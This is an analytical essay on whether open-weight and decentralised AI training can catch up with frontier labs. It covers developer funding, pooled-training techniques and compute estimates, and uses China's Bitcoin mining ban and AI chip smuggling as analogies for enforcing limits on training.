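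Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports. The first was Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that Meta released in August under the Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October. Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model from an American company. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the change to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses wanting more control over their models. This is an outside analyst's view, and Meta may have had other reasons.

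Some Chinese companies have moved towards open releases and others away from them. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly after DeepSeek released R1, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba, whose Qwen models many other developers build on, showed signs of moving towards closed releases by April 2026, as Anson Ho noted in his essay for Epoch AI.

Baidu's decision suggests that one company's open release can make it harder for others to charge for comparable closed models. But a company with a clearly better model has more to lose by publishing it, which may be partly why open models trail. If Meta or Alibaba reached the frontier, it might keep its best model closed, even though an open release would matter most then.

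### Funding in late 2026

Several open-weight developers have raised more money than ever before.

| Developer | Notable open model in 2026 | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4, April | About $7.4 billion in June and about $15 billion in a later round |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | $3.5 billion in July, then a further round at a valuation of about $50 billion |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, weights public by 22 October | Hong Kong stock market listing in January |
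| Mistral | Large 4, 29 October | €3 billion in September, plus the $830 million loan |

DeepSeek's latest round implies a value of $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). That figure relies partly on unnamed sources, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify the details of the June round. Mistral announced its funding figures itself and says Samsung Electronics led the investment. Xiaomi, another Chinese company that publishes open models, needs outside investors less because it can use income from phones, cars and other products.

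These sums are large for young companies but small by the leaders' standards. DeepSeek's two rounds total less than half of OpenAI's roughly $50 billion compute budget for 2026. The $3.5 billion Moonshot raised in July would cover less than a month of that spending.

Much of the money also depends on investors' expectations. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is nearly 50 times the annual recurring revenue it reached in August. Moonshot may list its shares in early 2027 and DeepSeek later that year, but a market fall could disrupt their plans. On 20 November the S&P 500 entered a correction amid doubts about the AI boom. A longer fall would also hurt closed developers, which depend on outside capital too, so it wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between open and closed models.

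### Lambert's forecast

Lambert thinks the best open models will most likely continue to trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, which he calls "perpetual catch-up". Once open models are good enough at a task, they can do it far more cheaply, but by then closed models can do something more valuable, and customers pay for that. He is surprised that the gap hasn't grown more, given how much more the leading American companies can spend.

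Lambert expects that how long this lasts will depend on money. Most open models have few users, so he thinks many small and medium-sized developers will have to specialise or change their business. In mid-2026 he predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would be the first to have trouble raising funds, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later.

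The funding rounds since then count against the early part of that forecast, at least for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The longer-term question remains open because the amount a follower needs keeps rising. To match the recent growth in compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, a developer spending $500 million on a model today would need to spend $4.5 billion to $8 billion in two years. At a margin of $0.20 per million tokens, it would have to sell 22 to 40 quadrillion tokens to recover that cost.

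Growing demand could provide some of those sales. Open models may also catch up faster in each new era, as Cloutier and colleagues argue, but that doesn't by itself ensure that their developers get paid. A developer might match a closed model within four months and still lose most of the income to hosts.

### Sponsors that don't need to sell tokens

The best argument against Lambert's forecast is that a sponsor could pay for open models without recovering the cost from token sales. Lambert himself thinks this may happen. He expects governments and other institutions to become uneasy about depending on a few private companies for powerful AI, and he expects new ways of funding open models to emerge.

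By a rough calculation, a few governments could together sustain an open laboratory that follows the frontier, but one that leads it would need far more money. If half of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget goes to research, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research compute that year. A laboratory with a tenth of that budget would need $2.5 billion a year, or $500 million each from five governments. Matching OpenAI's research budget would take the same contribution from 50 governments.

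A consortium would also have to agree on where to put the chips, whom to hire and what to publish. Chinese laboratories get some of the benefits of a consortium without a formal agreement, because they build on one another's published methods. This sharing reduces duplicated research, though not the cost of each company's final training run. Lambert thinks it also makes China the most likely place for a discovery that could put open models ahead.

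Companies that sell products used alongside AI models have far more money than most public research bodies. Samsung, which led Mistral's funding round, makes memory for AI computers, and Tencent, one of DeepSeek's largest outside backers, has a cloud business. Both could benefit from wider use of AI even if their investments earned little directly. But such a company may only need an open model to be good, not the best in the world. Nvidia also has reason to limit its support, since its largest customers include companies that build or host closed models, and a free model that ruined their business could reduce its chip sales.

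Meta has the strongest combination of money, hardware and motive to build an open model at the frontier, and it could pay for one without needing to profit from it. But in 2026 it waited six months after launching Muse Spark to publish an open version.

Safety concerns may also limit what a well-funded developer publishes. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the open model less useful to attackers. In Moonshot's own tests, the published model solved 81 per cent of the problems on a hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restrictions.

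## Whether pooled computers could reach frontier scale

A developer without a rich sponsor could try to borrow computers instead of buying them. Universities, small cloud companies and owners of gaming PCs have chips that stand idle for part of the day, and decentralised training would combine them in a single run. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI have all trained models this way. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimate that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. At the rental prices used earlier, that would pay for less than a sixth of the Grok 4 run, even if none of it went to research or salaries, so these companies need other people to contribute chips.

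### Why home connections are too slow

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results repeatedly. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of text. The machines then average the changes they have calculated and apply that average to every copy before starting the next batch. In a data centre, the whole step can take less than a second.

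Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long the sharing would take for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, on machines that upload at 60 megabits a second, a typical home speed:

time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving. V3's training took about 235,000 such exchanges, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within ten minutes, the model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

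Home computers are also unreliable. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the run about once every three hours (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Meta could replace the faulty chip and restart from a saved copy. In a volunteer network, machines leave every few minutes, and standard training software halts the entire run when one does.

Outsiders have to find ways to train over slow connections, but a company that owns several large sites can lay its own cables between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, with links 100 million times as fast as the home connection in the V3 example. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

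### Sending less data

Most pooled runs reduce traffic by sharing updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before comparing results with the others. If the shared parameters are θ and machine r ends up with θ_r, the network updates the shared parameters like this:

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θ_r)

Here α controls how far the parameters move. According to Epoch AI, machines can train for up to 500 steps without communicating and lose only a little quality, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold. At 500 steps, the 5,000 years in the V3 example would fall to 10.

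Machines can also compress each update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how Covenant AI's network sends only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096. Each one takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, compared with 32 bits for every number in an uncompressed update. The saving is:

(4,096 ÷ 64) × 32 ÷ (2 + 12) ≈ 146

The machine keeps the changes it left out and adds them to its next update, so small changes are eventually sent. Covenant's machines share updates every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction in data sent to about 4,400-fold. The same reduction would shorten the 5,000 years to about 14 months.

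These methods have made waiting a minor problem in practice. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then shared updates for 8 minutes, so its chips were training 82 per cent of the time. Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters, but it communicated for 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training, so its chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time.

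A network that anyone can join also has to deal with cheats, particularly if it pays contributors. Covenant's software tests a sample of the updates by measuring whether each one reduces the model's errors. It also checks whether an update helps more on the data assigned to the participant who sent it than on other data, since a copied update would fail this test. Finally, it scales the updates so that no single participant can dominate the average.

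### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and its successors require every participant to hold the whole model. Covenant's participants each needed at least eight B200s, which are expensive Nvidia data-centre chips, so although anyone could join in principle, someone with only a gaming PC could not take part.

Pluralis divides the model itself among machines. It split the layers of Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, into seven stages and gave each machine one stage. A batch of text passes through one machine per stage, and if a machine fails, the software sends the batch to another that holds the same stage. Pluralis compresses the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. This method gets easier with larger models, because as layers get wider, the data passing between stages grows in proportion to the width, while the computation grows with the square of the width.

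The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised group of H100s would have, and that the model learned almost as well.

Training Pluralis-8B still took only about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At 170,000 tokens a second, the network did about as much useful work as 30 H100s running at 30 per cent utilisation. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, nevertheless cites the run as evidence of a race to train "frontier-scale models" outside data centres.

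### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning works better over slow connections than pre-training does, because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which each machine can do without waiting for the others. Each machine downloads the current model, generates attempts and sends them back as text, while a central group of chips updates the parameters. The attempts may come from a version of the model that is a few updates old, but training usually still works.

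Prime Intellect used this design for INTELLECT-2, which coordinated more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that adjusted the parameters. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they can't tell whether decentralised training was the cause.

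A smaller experiment worked better. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi used 14 Apple computers in four countries to generate attempts for a single B200, which did all the training. The model had to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate rose from 29 to 63 per cent. Sending the full 9-gigabyte model to each Mac would have taken about ten minutes on a typical connection. But the Macs stored each parameter in a rounded form, and most training updates were too small to change the rounded value. Miahi sent only the values that changed, which made each download about 110 times smaller.

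Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a finished product that the company post-trained entirely on its own network of pooled machines. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2. All three projects started with a model that someone else had already pre-trained.

### The largest pooled runs

Pre-training runs give a better idea of how much computing power these networks can assemble. The table lists each run's estimated compute, based on the number of tokens and the parameters in use, and its estimated cost, based on the same assumptions as for the Grok 4 run. It includes Marin and Grok 4, which are not pooled runs, for comparison.

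| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Equivalent rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | $110,000 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | $540,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | $900,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | $50,000 |
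| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 | $9,000 |
| Marin (started by September 2026) | 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4.7 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | not disclosed | not disclosed | 5 × 10^26 | $940 million |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest pooled run whose details outsiders can examine. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's newer 13-billion-parameter run, which used far less data, as a test of its system. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary connections in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B appeared. 0G also announced that it had begun retraining the model in public and would publish the weights and test results.

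One donor can provide several times as much compute as the largest pooled run used. In September 2026 the research group Open Athena announced that a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife had donated the chips for Marin, a fully public training run. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), pre-training should finish on 1 December. The run will use about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

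Covenant-72B shows that pooled training can produce a competent model for its compute. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data, though Llama 2 was slightly ahead on some other tests. But Llama 2 was never at the frontier, and it came out in July 2023, 32 months before Covenant-72B. Earlier pooled models did much worse on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent. An early version of Consilience 40B scored 24.2 per cent, about the same as guessing among four answers.

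### How much compute pooling wastes

When machines train separately for long periods, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them recovers only part of what each one learned. The loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI reports that in DiLoCo tests, going from one node to eight had the same effect as reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. (A node can be anything from one computer to a whole data centre.) If every eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then with N nodes:

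extra compute needed = 1.5^(ln N ÷ ln 8)

This gives a factor of 1.8 for 20 nodes, the most that Covenant used at once, and about 6 for 10,000 nodes. Epoch AI acknowledges that the second figure is a long extrapolation from eight nodes, and newer methods may lose less. INTELLECT-1 is mildly encouraging because its capability score was close to that of a centralised model trained with similar compute at around the same time.

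If the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag formula implies that a sixfold loss would put a developer about eight months further behind. A network can limit the loss by accepting only a few large participants. But an organisation with hundreds of data-centre chips can easily rent them out or train its own models, so it needs the network less.

### When pooled runs might catch up

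In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. Pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap was closing by a factor of four each year. If both trends continued, the time needed to close it would be:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that pooled training runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which corresponds to a roughly 2,000-fold gap in compute. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, and rounding probably explains the difference. On these figures, pooled runs would catch up between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

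Recent runs make even that date look optimistic. Covenant-72B came out about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, which is growth of roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, pooled runs would never catch up with a frontier that was also growing fivefold a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold average includes several years when the runs were so small that rapid growth was easy. If 20-fold annual growth had continued after Covenant-72B, a pooled run would have reached about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by November 2026, but none of the runs in the table came close to that.

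Epoch AI also estimates that Covenant's network performed 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, about 300 times fewer than the largest data centres of late 2025. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply a much lower rate for the Covenant-72B run. An average of 17 participants each processed about 12 million tokens in every 21-minute round. At that pace, the whole run would have taken about 80 days, which works out at 7 × 10^16 operations a second. Grok 4's training would take more than 200 years at that rate.

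### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To judge how large a pooled network could become, Epoch AI looked at two that already exist. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, for medical research. At its peak it could perform 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. If an equally powerful network trained a model for 100 days, the total would be:

2.43 × 10^18 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

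This total is about what training GPT-4 took and one twenty-fifth of what Grok 4 took. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the network stays at its peak and that every chip runs at full speed. At 30 per cent utilisation, the total falls to 6 × 10^24 operations. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins and training AI are very different kinds of computing, so the conversion is rough.

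Bitcoin is the more ambitious comparison. The network pays people to run specialised machines that secure its transactions, and Epoch AI values the equipment at about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's. The mining machines can't train a model, but the comparison shows how much investment a payment scheme can attract when no single company is in charge.

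Even $30 billion is modest for the leading companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on capital projects in about two weeks.

From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 compute, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. The two estimates are inconsistent, because at the runs' growth rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. These increases would take three to six years only at fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap with the frontier was closing. Even at the higher limit, pooled runs would still be about 20 times smaller than frontier runs, because a frontier growing fivefold a year would grow nearly 100-fold in the time pooled runs took to grow 5,000-fold.

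### Who would contribute the chips

Sceptics used to focus on the network. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said that training a frontier model on ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. He was less sure about reinforcement learning. Decentralized runs since then have weakened his argument but not refuted it, because none has come near frontier scale. Epoch AI later concluded that network connections probably won't prevent a frontier-sized run and that obtaining enough chips is the harder problem.

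Pluralis has the most developed answer to that problem. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), the company's Alexander Long concedes that volunteers alone can't match a large company. He proposes paying contributors with shares in the finished model, in proportion to the computing they provide. He notes that Bitcoin miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much power as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. If payment could attract computing on that scale, a network could train larger models than any single company.

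The comparison has become less favourable since 2024. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts by Long's method, so the 70-fold advantage had shrunk to about 14-fold. Electricity is also a misleading measure. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a gigawatt of Bitcoin mining costs about $2 billion to build, compared with about $38 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre. Miners could assemble so much power because their machines were comparatively cheap.

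In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) also answers the objection that pooled training will always cost more. Home computers need no special cooling, which he says makes up about 40 per cent of a data centre's operating costs, and small sites can use cheap electricity that would otherwise be wasted. He admits that small machines may use more energy for the same work. He thinks cost matters less than quality, because users will choose the best model and their payments will cover a more expensive training run.

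That argument works only if the network can produce the best model, which means competing for chips. An H100's owner can rent it out for about $2 an hour today, whereas a share in an unfinished model may end up worthless. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025 and thinks many of them could be idle for long periods, but it doubts that a pooled project could use more than a fraction of them. If contributors wanted the market rent, repeating Grok 4's run at Pluralis-8B's efficiency would cost about $1.5 billion, compared with $940 million in an ordinary cluster. With the sixfold loss of efficiency projected for 10,000 nodes, it would cost $5.6 billion.

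Consumer graphics cards are easier to obtain because their owners have fewer ways to earn money from them. But the Pluralis-8B network would have to be about 6,600 times as large to train Grok 4 in 100 days, even if it lost no further efficiency as it grew.

Better methods for pooled training won't solve this problem, because they don't add chips and the leaders can use them too. Google DeepMind and Meta have both published research on such methods, which can help them reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

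Under Long's payment scheme, contributors would own the model together, but its weights would not be open, which is a further drawback for supporters of open models. If anyone could download the finished model, hosting companies could run it more cheaply than the network, and the contributors' shares would be worth little. Long therefore wants each machine to hold only a piece of the weights, so that no one has a complete copy.

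## What smuggled chips and banned Bitcoin mining show

Two restricted markets offer some evidence on whether computing that needs a lot of capital can continue illegally. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and since October 2022 the United States has controlled exports of the best AI chips to China. Neither restriction has ended the activity it targets. But both differ from a ban on frontier training, because mining machines don't have to work together and the Chinese companies that buy smuggled chips usually operate lawfully at home.

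### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and their machines can only find the answer by guessing. The hashrate is the number of guesses the machines make each second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Researchers can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly miners find solutions, but locating the machines is much harder.

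The best-known estimates for the years around the ban come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) puts China's share of the world's hashrate at 75.5 per cent in September 2019 and 46 per cent in April 2021. China's share was already falling quickly before the ban, so the ban can't have caused the whole decline since 2019.

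China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 and imposed a blanket ban in September. World hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June, roughly China's share at the time. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) takes this as a sign that Chinese miners all stopped at once. China's recorded share was about zero in July and August, but jumped to 22.3 per cent in September. It was still 21.1 per cent in January 2022, second only to the United States.

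Much of the industry moved abroad. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), world hashrate fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021 but had almost recovered by the end of the year. American hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June to 43 EH/s in August. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled between April and August, to 18 per cent, but power shortages, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered miners then reduced it. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. The United States, which already had cheap power and plenty of capital, made the most lasting gains, so the move only partly supports the idea that banned industries settle in countries with lenient rules.

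### Locating hidden machines

Most miners join pools, which combine their machines' guesses and share the rewards. A pool can use its members' internet addresses to estimate which countries they are in. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools, with 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hashrate between them, supplied these estimates. The centre assumed that other miners were spread across countries in the same way. Most of these pools began in China, so the sample may have overstated China's share.

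Miners can also disguise their locations. In August 2021 Germany and Ireland together appeared to have more than 9 per cent of the world's hashrate, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. It doubts that Chinese miners could have built so much hidden capacity in the month before September. It thinks many had been mining secretly and became less careful about hiding their location once the initial shock had passed.

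The centre's figures support this explanation. They imply that world hashrate rose by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's recorded hashrate rose by 30 EH/s. If both figures were right, the rest of the world would have lost 14 EH/s in a month when the industry was recovering. More likely, about half of China's September hashrate was already running in August, and the pools had attributed it to other countries. The recorded zero was therefore too low. But world hashrate can be measured without knowing where miners are, so its fall in June shows that the initial shutdown was real.

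Cambridge has not updated its map since January 2022. The 2025 *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* surveyed 49 companies with 48 per cent of the world's hashrate but has no data from China.

More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining-services company Luxor. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of data from mining pools, sales of mining machines and use of the software that controls them. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. The figure is hard to check. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) notes that the public data has no regional breakdown for China, and that secrecy makes reports of large mines in Xinjiang difficult to confirm.

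Sales of mining machines provide a partial check. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025) summarises a Reuters investigation from November 2025. According to company filings cited by Reuters, the manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. A source told Reuters that China accounted for more than half of Canaan's sales in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan is only one manufacturer, and some buyers may have sent their machines abroad, but the trend would be hard to explain if mining in China had nearly ended. Reuters also cited the analytics firm CryptoQuant's estimate that China had 15 to 20 per cent of world mining capacity, somewhat more than Hashrate Index found.

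| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Chinese hashrate | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | – | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | – | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
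| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index |

The two organisations use different methods, which may explain part of the fall from 21 to 14 per cent. China's hashrate more than tripled over the same period, though newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. The companies in Cambridge's survey used 7.3 gigawatts to produce 268 EH/s. At that efficiency, China's 145 EH/s would need about 4 gigawatts, which is a lot of power for a banned industry.

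### How strictly China enforces the ban

Mining on this scale probably depends on officials who tolerate it. Hashrate Index calls the Chinese industry "underground and semi-tolerated". According to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner* (2022), some provinces charged miners higher electricity prices as a penalty, and the national anti-corruption agency warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine. An executive quoted by Blockhead attributes the revival to regional economic incentives. The Chinese case therefore shows how much mining can survive when local authorities enforce a ban unevenly.

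Stricter enforcement does seem to reduce mining. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang went offline in December 2025 during major shutdowns. China's estimated hashrate fell by 14 per cent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while the world total rose slightly.

China's hashrate fell by another 8 per cent in the first half of 2026. World hashrate fell by 12 per cent over the same months because a drop in Bitcoin's price had made older machines unprofitable. China's share therefore rose slightly. In his update for the third quarter, Philpot attributes China's decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but low profits alone could explain it.

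### How many chips reach China illegally

Smuggled AI chips are a closer comparison with illegal training, since buyers can use them to train models. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, roughly a third of China's, and about as much as xAI had at the time. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

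Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with chips that allegedly left legal supply chains. Court documents and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and investigators have surely missed other cases, so the calculation is roughly:

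smuggled total = alleged total × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half the alleged chips reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which allows for many possible values, gives a median of 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI chose a central value of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the example above, a rate of 10 per cent would give a total of 1.4 million, and a rate of 80 per cent would give about 180,000.

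Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The indictment states that $510 million of it reached China, though Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half did. The other case rests on reports that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

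Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 and an even wider range than the first method. Epoch AI averages the two results, with more weight on the first.

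Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central estimate, these chips made up about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to 2025, and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on the CNAS model, so an error in CNAS's assumptions could affect all three estimates.

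Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling grew from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, as smugglers moved more chips and newer ones. Stricter rules probably contributed. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times found that Chinese dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips over roughly the next three months.

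### Prices and buyers

Chinese buyers pay more for smuggled chips, but the premium seems too small to deter a well-funded company. Epoch AI puts resale prices at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. It lists three reported sales of chips roughly equivalent to the H100:

| Chips | Manufacturer's price | Resale price | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | About $50 million | $103 million | $52,000 |
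| 2,400 | Not given | $120 million | $50,000 |
| 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | $48,000 |

The premium was about 100 per cent in the first sale and 28 per cent in the third. These prices are for complete servers, so the last column overstates the cost of the chip itself. Scarcity does not always make chips more expensive to use. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

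A laboratory that paid double for all its hardware would get half the computing power for the same money, which by the earlier lag formula would put it about three months further behind. At 1.5 times the price, the extra delay would be just under two months. For a company with enough money, then, the limited number of smuggled chips may be a bigger problem than their price.

The buyers include ordinary businesses. A Chinese electrical-appliance company bought the 2,400 chips in the table, and another seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so these companies avoid most of the handicaps Peter Reuter found in illegal businesses, such as scarce credit and the risk of seizure.

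They don't fully apply to Chinese dealers either, which may explain why some have grown large. One dealer reportedly sold $400 million of chips while the United States restricted the H20. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. A dealer who faced arrest at home would find it much harder to advertise.

An illegal laboratory would have to pay the smuggler's premium and also risk losing the chips later. For the $1 billion cluster in the earlier example, a legal owner needs to earn $264 million a year. If the cluster cost twice as much and the authorities had a 20 per cent chance of seizing it each year, the owner would need $942 million a year. Chinese buyers have shown that they will pay the premium, but their purchases don't show who would pay it and also accept that risk of seizure.

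### Work that can and can't be divided

Mining is easy to divide because each machine guesses independently. A miner with a thousandth of the machines earns about a thousandth of the rewards, and a raid on one mine doesn't affect the others. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists small, scattered sites among the main reasons Chinese miners have avoided detection. Miners can also sell their bitcoin easily, since a bitcoin from an illegal mine is worth as much as any other.

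A frontier training run can't be split so easily. Suppose a developer divides one among N hidden sites, and the authorities have a probability p of finding each site in a year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that every site survives for t years is:

(1 − p)^(N × t)

If p is 20 per cent and a training run lasts six months, a single site has an 89 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that every site survives is 33 per cent with ten sites and below half a per cent with 50. Miners facing the same risk would expect to keep 89 per cent of their machines, however many sites they used.

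Smaller sites may be harder to find, but splitting a run among ten sites improves its chance of finishing undisturbed only if each site's risk of disruption is less than about a tenth of the large site's. With pooled training methods, a run might survive a raid with some loss of efficiency, but the connections between sites could help investigators who found one site locate the rest.

Electricity use alone would not necessarily reveal a large cluster. The 100,000 H100s that could complete the Grok 4 run in six and a half months would themselves draw about 70 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of the estimated consumption of Chinese mining. But miners spread their consumption across many sites, and Forkast reports that Chinese authorities have still located hidden mines through unusual electricity use. Miners can also use surplus power that is available only some of the time. Ethan Vera, Luxor's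 chief operating officer, told Philpot that mines can shut down instantly when electricity is scarce, which AI sites can't yet do.

Mining also needs less capital. At the earlier figure of $2 billion per gigawatt, the equipment behind China's 4 gigawatts of mining would cost around $8 billion, divided among many owners. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that high-performance computing earns much more per unit of electricity than mining, but costs so much more to set up that many people who can afford to mine can't afford it.

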